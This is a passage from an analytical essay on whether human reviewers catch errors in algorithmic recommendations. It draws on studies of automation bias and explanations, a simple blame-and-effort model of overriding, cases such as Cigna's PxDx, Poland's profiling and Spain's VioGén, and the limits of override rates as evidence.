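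*Complementary Vulnerabilities* makes the general point that a second reader adds safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Suppose a system gets 50 cases in 1,000 wrong and a reviewer working alone would get 100 wrong. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the reviewer could catch about 45 of the system's 50. If all 50 fall among the reviewer's own 100, the reviewer catches none. So someone who is right 90% of the time could catch anywhere from none to all of a system's errors, even with no automation bias. Without the tool, the Nottingham readers could find most of the cancers it missed, but they lost much of that advantage when they used it.

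HMRC's payroll check worked because it gave officers a fact that the travel data lacked. But extra information helps only if reviewers have time to use it. In workshops run by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*), 12 psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had model solutions, the students' answers and the AI's marks, but only 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many checked every test anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know where the system tended to go wrong so that they could concentrate on those answers. The researchers did not test whether knowing this would help reviewers catch more errors.

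### Reasons that persuade

A reviewer who reads the system's reasons for recommending a rejection may still not notice that they are bad. Language models write fluent reasons for wrong answers as easily as for right ones, and a reader can mistake the fluency for evidence.

Researchers from Harvard Business School and elsewhere worked with MIT Solve, which runs innovation competitions, to test how written reasons for a recommendation affect reviewers. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. One group saw no recommendation, a second saw a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, a language model since surpassed by newer ones, and a third saw the recommendation with its reasons.

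In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 decisions from the experiment. Screeners who saw the AI's recommendations made matching decisions more often than those who didn't, especially when the AI advised rejection. The conference abstract gives the difference as 19%, but the working paper's abstract, reprinted by Ethical Psychology (2025), gives 19 percentage points. The second figure is more plausible because *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone, puts agreement at roughly 75% in both AI groups and 54% in the group without AI.

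In 2025 the researchers wrote that both AI groups made better decisions than people working alone, and that reasons added nothing to the bare recommendation. In the newer version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. Screeners who read the reasons were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, even when it was wrong, so they turned down more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. In both versions, the reasons made people more compliant but no more accurate. "Wrong" here means that the expert panel disagreed, since nobody yet knows which ideas would have succeeded.

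Seeing an AI's reasoning can also lead reviewers to make less use of what they already know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 online participants acted as hiring managers. They saw ratings of each applicant's education, experience and personality fit. The personality rating represented impressions from meeting the applicant in person, which the AI could not know, and it carried the most weight in determining who was a good hire. Showing participants the AI's reasoning raised their trust in the AI and led them to make less use of the personality rating.

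Explanations can still help in some conditions. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task itself. In an earlier reading comprehension experiment, checking the AI's explanation took as much effort as reading the passage, so participants just accepted the answer. On this view, a good explanation makes the answer easy to check. For example, an officer can test a travel match in seconds if a note says that the parent received wages from a British employer last month. A paragraph on why the parent has probably emigrated gives the officer nothing to check.

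*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that people who can verify an answer themselves don't need an explanation, so the people who rely on explanations, who are also the easiest to mislead, are mostly those who know enough to follow them but not enough to check the result.

The results are somewhat better for trained professionals. DHInsights, a digital health publication, reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which explanations written by a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses beyond the AI's prediction alone, but did bring their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. This could help in practice if unsure physicians then asked a colleague for a second opinion.

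Some people prefer not to know the reasons for a recommendation, so providing an explanation doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, describes an experiment with real requests for $10,000 loans, in which participants playing lending officers often chose not to learn why the AI considered one borrower riskier than another.

### Skill that fades without practice

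The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. The remaining work is the cases the machine can't handle, so the operator needs more skill than before but gets less practice, because the machine does everything else.

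The same thing could happen to reviewers. A caseworker who used to assess 30 claims a week from scratch knows what an odd one looks like. After five years of approving recommendations, that caseworker may have lost this skill, and a new colleague may never have learned it. An editorial published with the Nottingham study makes a similar point about training young radiologists.

There is less evidence on loss of skill, because it happens too slowly to show up in a short experiment. Schlicker and colleagues cite a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which doctors who had become used to AI assistance found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. Because the study was observational, other changes in the clinics over the same period, such as different patients or heavier workloads, could also explain the result.

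Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time so that they keep their skills. Requiring reviewers to judge some cases before seeing the recommendation would work similarly. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this step may preserve diagnostic skill, although it takes extra time and did not raise accuracy in their experiment. An employer might therefore have reason to keep it so that reviewers can still catch wrong recommendations in the future.

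### When reviewers do catch errors

Some experiments have reduced automation bias considerably. Two researchers at the Wharton business school use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgement as one's own. *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes one of their experiments, in which participants with AI were more confident in their answers than those without it, although the AI was wrong half the time. In another experiment, small payments and immediate feedback for correct answers raised the rate at which participants overruled the faulty AI by 19 percentage points. A 30-second timer lowered the rate by 12 points.

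Participants could thus detect many more errors than they normally did, and whether they did so depended partly on conditions an employer controls. Of these conditions, feedback is the hardest to reproduce at work. A loan officer never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a benefits officer may not hear from a family that gave up on its claim.

Expertise sometimes protects people completely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without AI. The very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI. In the mammography study, by contrast, even veterans missed more than half of the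 errors. The results may differ because the aneurysm result concerns false alarms, which an expert can inspect and dismiss. Both studies had only a handful of very experienced readers, so the difference could also be due to chance.

Reviewers sometimes change their minds after seeing the output because it points out something they missed, rather than because they defer to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their first assessments. When they changed the category, about as many said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as said that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI.

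Reviewers who rely on a model indiscriminately can still become more accurate on average. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 throat specialists across China made an initial classification for each patient, then looked at a card that a language model had produced from recordings of the patient's voice. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. Accuracy rose when the model was right and fell when the model was wrong, and the clinicians were not clearly more likely to adopt its correct recommendations than its incorrect ones.

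Patients as a group were better off, but the clinicians were not filtering out the model's errors. Like half of the heart-sound physicians, they had made their own judgment first, and this did not enable them to tell good advice from bad. The study had no group that reconsidered without the card, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look.

### From the laboratory to daily work

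The percentages from these experiments do not transfer to an ordinary office. Researchers need enough errors to measure, so they use far more than a working system would produce. In the main mammography set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and in the last heart-sound block, all of them were. Reviewers who see an error every few minutes are much more likely to become suspicious than those who see one a month, so real catch rates could be lower than those in the laboratory. Fatigue, competing tasks and time pressure could also lower them.

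In other ways, working reviewers are better placed than the heart-sound physicians, who could not examine the patient, see vital signs, or spend months learning how the system tends to behave. The child welfare staff in Green's Allegheny County example did override many errors in real cases.

The mechanisms are likely to generalize better than the numbers, since wrong advice has misled several kinds of expert in several kinds of task. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports controlled evidence of this in mammography, chest radiography and pathology. In the chest radiography work, clinicians followed incorrect advice even after researchers told them that the system was unreliable, so the awareness called for by the AI Act's provision on automation bias may not be enough. According to the review, no comparable experiment has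 tested sonographers during live scanning, and it presents its conclusions about them as extrapolation. Applying the same results to benefits officers or recruiters requires further extrapolation.

The experiments also leave out the social pressures of the job. A participant who overrules the AI doesn't have to justify it to a manager and doesn't risk missing a target or losing the next contract.

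## How workplaces make disagreement costly

A reviewer can see that a recommendation is wrong and still accept it, because disagreeing may annoy a manager or take time the reviewer doesn't have. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on the mental limits that make people rely too much on automated systems and neglected the setting in which reviewers work.

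### When accepting is the safer choice

The following simple model is only an illustration of how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that a recommendation is wrong. The reviewer receives blame *A* for accepting a wrong recommendation and blame *B* for overriding a right one. Overriding also takes extra effort *c*, whether or not the reviewer is right, while accepting takes a click.

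| | Recommendation is wrong | Recommendation is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | *A* | 0 |
| **Reviewer overrides** | *c* | *B* + *c* |

On average, accepting costs the reviewer *pA* and overriding costs (1 − *p*)*B* + *c*. Overriding pays only if

(1 − *p*)*B* + *c* < *pA*, which rearranges to *p* > (*c* + *B*)/(*A* + *B*).

The right-hand side is the reviewer's threshold, or how sure they must be that the system is wrong before it is worth saying so. *A* and *B* are averages that account for the chance that nobody notices the mistake. If an accepted error would cause a reviewer 100 units of trouble when discovered, but only one in 100 is discovered, *A* is 1. A reviewer who would feel guilty about harming a claimant has a higher *A* than one who wouldn't.

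| *A* | *B* | *c* | Threshold | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | Never overrides |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Never overrides |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | Overrides when more than 60% sure |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | Overrides when an error is more likely than not |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | Overrides on a modest suspicion |

With *A* = 1, *B* = 8 and *c* = 1, even a reviewer who is certain of an error gains nothing by overriding, so a reviewer could spot every error and still have a catch rate of zero. With *A* = 5, *B* = 5 and *c* = 1, the reviewer overrides when more than 60% sure that the recommendation is wrong. If the two kinds of mistake do equal harm to the public, that threshold is slightly too high, because the reviewer accepts recommendations they think are 50% to 60% likely to be wrong.

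The second row shows that an employer could promise never to punish a mistaken override and change nothing. If passing an error is no worse for the reviewer than the work of correcting it (*c* is at least as large as *A*), the threshold reaches 1 regardless of *B*. Where *A* is well above *c*, the same promise has a large effect, perhaps too large, since a reviewer who overrides at 20% suspicion will overturn many correct recommendations.

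McLaughlin and Spiess develop a more general model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022). In their main version, departing from a recommendation increases the penalty for a wrong decision, much as *B* does here. They also consider a version that penalizes any departure, even a correct one, as *c* does here. The decision-maker follows a threshold in that version too.

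The illustration takes *p* as given, but a reviewer often has to do some work to find out whether a recommendation looks wrong. A reviewer who would accept the recommendation regardless of what the file contained has no selfish reason to open the file. A workplace that makes overriding pointless can therefore also produce the inattention that psychologists attribute to automation bias, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which of the two is the cause.

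### Polish clerks who distrusted the computer

The Polish algorithm sorted job seekers into three "profiles" using 24 pieces of information. Eight were collected at registration, and the rest came from an interview in which a clerk matched each answer to a fixed list. The list for the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, 2% of the unemployed fell into the first profile, 65% into the second and 33% into the third. People in the second profile had access to the most help. Those in the third, who often had a chronic illness, a disability or an addiction, could in practice expect very little.

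Clerks could refuse the computer's choice, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. It is hard to explain such a low rate by trust in the computer, because in a government evaluation 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. These figures don't reveal how many errors clerks recognised, since a job centre can find a category useless without thinking it wrong for a particular person.

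Each term in the model has a counterpart in the Polish offices. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, which raised *c*. They also feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, which raised *B*. The EDPS reports that the local managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides likewise feared scrutiny from higher authorities. *A* was probably low, since the law gave job seekers no right to learn how the system had categorised them or to challenge the result, though some complained under general administrative law.

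*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) studies the same offices through interviews, documents and statistics. It concludes that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, partly because of policy and management. Some staff also worked around the system without openly correcting it. A clerk could in principle do this at the interview by choosing whichever permitted answer led to a better profile. That would avoid an argument with a supervisor and leave no override on record.

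The labour ministry had described profiling as an advisory tool, but it also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions. AlgorithmWatch found that in many areas the computer's output in effect determined the decision, while in others staff treated it as one part of a broader assessment. Because the software was the same everywhere, this variation supports the view that local management mattered.

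In 2018 Poland's constitutional court ruled, on grounds unrelated to human review, that parliament rather than the government should have specified which data the system could use. The government responded by moving to abolish the system by December 2019.

### Cigna and the cost of opening a file

In 2023 the newsroom ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna let its doctors reject claims in bulk. A program called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") checked whether a claimed procedure matched the patient's diagnosis. According to later lawsuits, large numbers of claims that failed the check went to doctors who signed off on the denials. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* repeats ProPublica's figures of more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022 and an average of 1.2 seconds spent on each.

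At that rate, doctors would have spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, so any doctor who began opening files would have needed far more time than the process allowed. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports the allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month, which would have left her less than ten seconds for each even if she had done nothing else in a 160-hour working month. ProPublica and the law firm behind one of the suits inferred from internal documents that doctors must have been confirming the denials in batches, rather than looking at each claim for a second or so.

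If that is right, Cigna's doctors would rarely have seen anything to disagree with, so they are a poor example of people who saw errors and kept quiet. They fit the part of the model in which nobody opens the file. They may also have faced little blame for passing an error, since a wrong denial comes to light mainly when the patient appeals. The Becker's article *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims* cites ProPublica's report that Cigna's review process may save the company millions of dollars a year when members do not appeal.

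Cigna rejects this account. A spokesperson told Becker's that PxDx is "a simple tool to accelerate physician payments" that the press has badly misrepresented. In court, the company called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the suits misunderstand how the process works and when Cigna uses it. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, it described the review as standard in the industry and similar to processes long used by CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Matching procedure codes to diagnosis codes may well be routine, but that would not settle whether a doctor reviewed each denial, which the plaintiffs say Cigna's own policies promised.

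One plaintiff withdrew a parallel suit in Connecticut in November 2023. In the main case, in California, Cigna won a partial victory, but on 31 March 2025 a federal court allowed the class action to proceed, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). Such a ruling decides whether the complaint deserves a hearing but does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. A central question is whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that California's insurance law requires.

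### Targets and written reasons

An employer can also discourage overrides by telling staff to keep results close to a tool's forecasts. NaviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long a patient would need nursing home care after leaving hospital. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers set staff a target of keeping stays within 3% of the forecast, and later within 1%. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if managers applied the target to a whole caseload, an employee who supported a longer stay for one patient would have to offset it with shorter stays for others.

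Such a target penalises a justified departure as much as a mistaken one, so in the model it adds to *c*. It is more damaging than a rule against careless overrides because an employee can reduce the risk of *B* by gathering better evidence, but no evidence about the patient removes the penalty for missing the target. Robodebt's targets for issuing debt notices penalised careful checking in a similar way.

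UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It said that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's coverage criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Families of patients sued the company in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of their claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. Even if the company's description of the tool is accurate, the target could still have shaped what staff recommended, because it required them to stay close to the tool's forecast.

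The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, reportedly placed a smaller burden on officials who disagreed with its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool, which recommends cases for them to act on. Documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, and reported on by the Guardian in November 2024, indicate that officials must write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The Home Office says that the tool follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, that it makes work more efficient by helping to order it, and that a person remains responsible for every decision.

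Written reasons help supervisors see where the tool fails and make it harder for an official to override it out of prejudice, but officials have to give them only when they override. If accepting took as much work as overriding, *c* would disappear from the comparison. The threshold would then fall from 0.6 to 0.5 when *A* and *B* are both 5, but only from 1 to about 0.89 when *A* = 1 and *B* = 8. How far the requirement discourages disagreement also depends partly on caseload, since writing a paragraph is a small burden for an official with ten cases a day and a heavy one for an official with 200.

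### Does blame really change decisions?

These cases show the pressures on reviewers, but we can't tell from them whether reviewers defer because they fear blame or because they trust the system. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a setting where the two can be partly separated. Judges in Kentucky already had access to predictions of whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail (a payment for release from jail) if the predicted risk was low or moderate, but the state did not change how it calculated risk. If recommendations affected judges only by giving them information, this one should have had little effect.

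Judges instead became about 50% more likely to make the lenient decision in low- and moderate-risk cases. Part of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the predictions, since the policy also required them to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright attributes a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions to the recommendation itself in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, although the prediction could have added almost nothing to what judges already knew about them.

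Albright's explanation is that when a judge follows a recommendation to release a defendant who then commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. In the model's terms, following official advice lowers *A*. The data fit this explanation but do not record what judges feared. Some may have regarded the recommendation as the new policy and felt bound to follow it.

In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) describe an algorithm that seems to have removed caseworkers' protection from blame. In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, 86 caseworkers handled 3,183 job seekers. For a randomly chosen half of the job seekers, the caseworker saw a prediction of how long the person would remain unemployed. The canton wanted caseworkers to identify people at risk of long unemployment and help them early. Instead, caseworkers gave more attention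 to people who were predicted to be unemployed only briefly. Those people became more likely to get a second meeting within a month, and they found work sooner.

Caseworkers who didn't see a prediction gave no extra effort to people they expected to find work quickly, which counts against the explanation that caseworkers favour easy cases simply to improve the office's results. Arni and Körtner propose instead that the prediction let supervisors judge the caseworker. A long spell of unemployment after a favourable prediction would look like the caseworker's failure, whereas without a prediction the caseworker could blame a difficult labour market. The random assignment provides strong evidence that seeing the predictions changed behaviour. The evidence that blame was the reason is weaker, because Arni and Körtner infer it from the pattern of results and build their model to explain that pattern.

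The Kentucky algorithm recommended a decision, and judges who followed it could defend their choice whatever happened next. The Fribourg algorithm predicted a result, and supervisors could judge caseworkers against that prediction. An organisation that wants to know how its own system affects reviewers therefore has to ask what supervisors can see afterwards and who that information makes look bad.

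### Loyalty to the company's interests

A reviewer may also go along with a bad recommendation because it serves the employer. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested human oversight of biased recommendations in a 2025 study by Gaudeul and colleagues, which the EDPS summarises. The study combined experiments with 1,400 human resources and lending professionals, interviews and workshops. Some participants saw an AI system's recommendations and others did not. One of the two systems tested was designed to reduce bias, and the other lacked that safeguard.

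Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them. The EDPS concludes that employees are reluctant to defy their organisation's goals, even discriminatory ones.

The first result may simply reflect a lack of information. Bias often shows only across many decisions, so a lender looking at one applicant may be unable to tell that a system treats women or foreigners worse. The preference for company interests is harder to explain this way, and it suggests that a promise not to punish overrides may achieve little. An employee who thinks that good work means protecting the firm's margins will not mind approving an unfair recommendation that protects them. In the model, *A* is then close to zero even if *B* is also zero.

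### When managers have a point

Managers who discourage overrides may sincerely believe that their staff make decisions worse by overriding the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and that most of them chose no better than chance. A court administrator who read this might reasonably want fewer overrides.

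Discouraging all overrides is a crude approach, though. In the model, a higher threshold removes the overrides reviewers are least sure of. This improves the remaining ones only if reviewers tend to be more confident when they are right, and the students who adjusted predicted mathematics scores were more likely to leave bad estimates alone than good ones. The study of judges also describes their overrides as a whole, and a minority of judges made overrides that did beat the algorithm. A manager who forbids everyone to disagree loses those corrections too and can no longer find out who was making them.

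### Taking the blame without having control

A low *A* may seem to conflict with the many scandals in which the person at the end of the process takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what the system did, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

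One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which years of automation had given them little practice. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, which were serious, and Elish does not claim that the pilots were blameless. She objects to explanations that blame only the last person who touched the controls and leave out the designers who gave that person such a difficult role. The EDPS quotes her observation that people do badly when they have to "jump into an emergency situation at the last minute".

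In 2018, an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. American accident investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, but also that Uber's system did not adequately ensure that drivers were paying attention. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. This is a harder case because she had more control than a clerk who cannot change a decision, so part of the blame was fairly hers. But the legal outcome is weak evidence of whether Uber was right to rely on one person staying alert through long, uneventful drives.

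Because most wrong decisions never become public, reviewers can face a low everyday *A* and still be punished severely after a disaster. Accepting a decision feels safe until a mistake is exposed. In the Detroit facial recognition case, the investigators took the blame only after a wrongful arrest had made the mistake visible.

Punishing reviewers more heavily cannot fix this if they have no way to recognise an error. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and nothing on the screen distinguishes those cases from the rest, so *p* is 0.05 for every recommendation. With *B* and *c* both at 1, a reviewer whose *A* is 10 has a threshold of about 0.18 and accepts everything. If the employer raises *A* to 40, the threshold drops just below 0.05 and the same reviewer rejects everything, including the 95% that were right.

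## What an override rate shows and hides

Blaming a reviewer more for missed errors can move their override rate from 0% to 100% without making them any better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. Organisations often look at the override rate first because they can usually calculate it from existing logs by counting the recommendations that reviewers changed. Finding out which recommendations reviewers should have changed takes far more work.

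### Two agencies with the same rate

Suppose a system makes *N* recommendations. Let *e* be its error rate, the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. The system produces *eN* wrong recommendations, and reviewers override a share *h* of them, which makes *ehN* justified overrides. They also override a share *f* of the (1 − *e*)*N* right ones. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives the override rate:

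*O* = *e*·*h* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

An agency that knows only *O* cannot work out the other three quantities. Even if it also knows *e*, many combinations of *h* and *f* give the same *O*, as two imaginary agencies illustrate.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 800 | 800 |
| Overrides | 200 | 200 |
| Overrides that were right | 150 | 20 |
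| Overrides that were wrong | 50 | 180 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted | 650 | 780 |
| **Errors left after review** | **700** | **960** |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 18.75% | 2.5% |
| False override rate | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The example assumes only two possible decisions, so overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it. Review removes 100 errors at Agency A and adds 160 at Agency B. Agency B's staff did little better than chance, since 20 of the 200 recommendations they overrode were wrong, and 200 picked at random would have included about 16 wrong ones. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. By that definition, Agency A's review is meaningful, although its reviewers miss four errors in five, and Agency B's is not.

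Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. With 800 wrong recommendations and 200 overrides, the final number of errors could be anywhere from 600 to 1,000. If the two kinds of mistake do unequal harm, the share of overrides that must be right for review to reduce harm is no longer half. If accepting a wrong recommendation were nine times as bad as overriding a right one, Agency B's 20 correct overrides would prevent as much harm as its 180 wrong ones caused (20 × 9 = 180).

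### What follows from the rate alone

The override rate limits the share of errors that reviewers can have caught. With 800 wrong recommendations and only 200 overrides, reviewers must have let through at least 600 errors, or 75%, even if every override was right. In general, the catch rate cannot exceed *O*/*e*, which is 2%/8%, or 25%, for both agencies. The 26% ceiling on HMRC's catch rate in its Child Benefit pilot came from the same calculation. This limit is hard for an agency to dispute because calculating it doesn't require judging whether any override was right.

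Working out what share of errors reviewers missed requires an estimate of the error rate. A vendor's accuracy figure may come from a different population, so it is safer to have someone else decide a random sample of the accepted cases again. A rough estimate is often enough. If Agency A knew only that between 6% and 10% of recommendations were wrong, it could still conclude that at least 67% of the errors had passed review, or at least 80% if the true rate was 10%.

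The override rate limits how many errors reviewers could have caught, but this limit is useful only when they override much less often than the system errs. If 8% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 8%, they may have caught every error or none. If reviewers override more often than the system errs, some of their overrides must be wrong. In this example, reviewers who override 12% have wrongly changed at least 4% of all recommendations.

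### When nobody overrides anything

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on using AI to write and test software, Ghanem (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measurable error rate is not reviewing. This inference is sound over thousands of cases but not over 20. Suppose that 8% of recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones and never overrides a correct one. The reviewer then overrides 4% of recommendations on average, but the chance of no overrides in 20 cases is 0.96²⁰, or 44%. In 100 cases it falls to under 2%.

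If reviewers override none of *n* independent decisions, their true override rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This limit comes from solving (1 − *O*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *O* is the override rate. Dividing 3/*n* by the error rate gives the highest plausible catch rate.

| Cases reviewed without an override | Highest plausible override rate | Highest plausible catch rate if 8% of recommendations are wrong | Highest plausible catch rate if 0.1% are wrong |
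|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | No limit | No limit |
| 100 | 3% | 37% | No limit |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 4% | No limit |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 30% |

At the higher error rate, 1,000 cases without an override are strong evidence that the reviewer catches almost nothing. They are little evidence of that at the lower rate, because the reviewer would have seen only about one error. Similarly, an engineer who has approved every command from an AI agent for a week may have seen none worth refusing.

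The table treats errors as independent, but they often cluster. A broken data feed might produce a hundred wrong recommendations in one day and none for the next three months, so a long run without overrides is more likely than the table implies. An override rate of zero also doesn't show why the reviewer overrode nothing. The reviewer may not have opened the files, may have lacked the information to spot an error, or may have spotted several and kept quiet, as some Polish clerks seem to have done in offices where staff overrode just under 1% of profiles.

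### VioGén: a famous figure with little behind it

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. An officer interviews the victim, looks at other evidence and answers a list of questions, and the software returns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. High levels bring patrols and monitoring of the abuser, while low ones mainly bring follow-up calls. Officials told The New York Times that police accept the software's level about 95% of the time (*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024).

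The figure comes from a 2014 study, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. It also appears in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by a research group whose offer of a free internal audit the ministry did not take up. These sources may all be repeating one measurement, and it describes an earlier version of the system. The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

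The 95% also includes cases in which officers had no choice. Officers may raise the risk level but never lower it, according to *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026), an article on risk assessment in Spain. An officer who thinks a level is too high must therefore accept it, which is logged as agreement.

According to Martínez Cristóbal, officers make few changes mainly because of their workload and the extra reports they must write to justify each one. Workload is a plausible cause, since a police union says that some officers are each responsible for more than 100 victims. He also argues that officials generally follow algorithms because they fear blame. That explains less here than it did in Poland, because raising a level is the cautious choice, and an officer who worries about being blamed for a later attack has a reason to override.

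Whether 5% is too low depends on how often the risk level is wrong, and it is hard to define what makes a risk estimate wrong. Interior ministry figures show that about 14% of women whom VioGén rated low risk, and 8% of those it rated negligible, later reported further harm. These ratings were not necessarily all errors. A low risk is not zero, and if nothing at the time distinguished the 14 in every 100 low-rated women who later reported harm from the other 86, an officer could not have known whose level to raise. For the purposes of review, a rating is wrong if the evidence available at the time, or easily obtainable, justified a higher one.

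That may have been so for Lobna Hemid, whose husband beat her with a piece of broken furniture in January 2022. VioGén rated her low risk, the police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours who had heard her screams told The New York Times that the police had not interviewed them. Her case counts the same in an override rate as an acceptance that turned out well.

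The newspaper also examined the ratings of 98 women whom a partner or former partner later killed, and found that 55 had been rated at low or negligible risk. The ministry objects that some of these killings took place more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. A sample made up only of victims also can't give an error rate. In 2024, 83% of active cases were rated at these two levels, compared with 56% of the women killed, so the ratings do seem to carry some information about danger. This comparison is rough because the two groups come from different years.

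An override rate misses corrections made by changing the information entered into the system. A woman identified as Luz told The New York Times that VioGén had repeatedly rated her low risk because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell local officers everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her level rose to extreme. The change probably came from fuller answers to the questionnaire, in which case an officer corrected a dangerous mistake without overriding the system's rating.

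A second official's agreement does not necessarily confirm the first's. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing VioGén's rating of negligible risk and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Counting the police and the judge as two separate checks on the rating would overstate how much checking took place.

### RisCanvi: agreement when most people are low risk

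Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate five risks, including violence in prison and reoffending after release. Staff enter information about each prisoner, usually every six months, and about 100 colleagues known as validators check whether the resulting risk level fits. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, the head of the rehabilitation service, as saying that the validators' result matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". Camps gave this estimate in an interview and did not break it down by type of risk.

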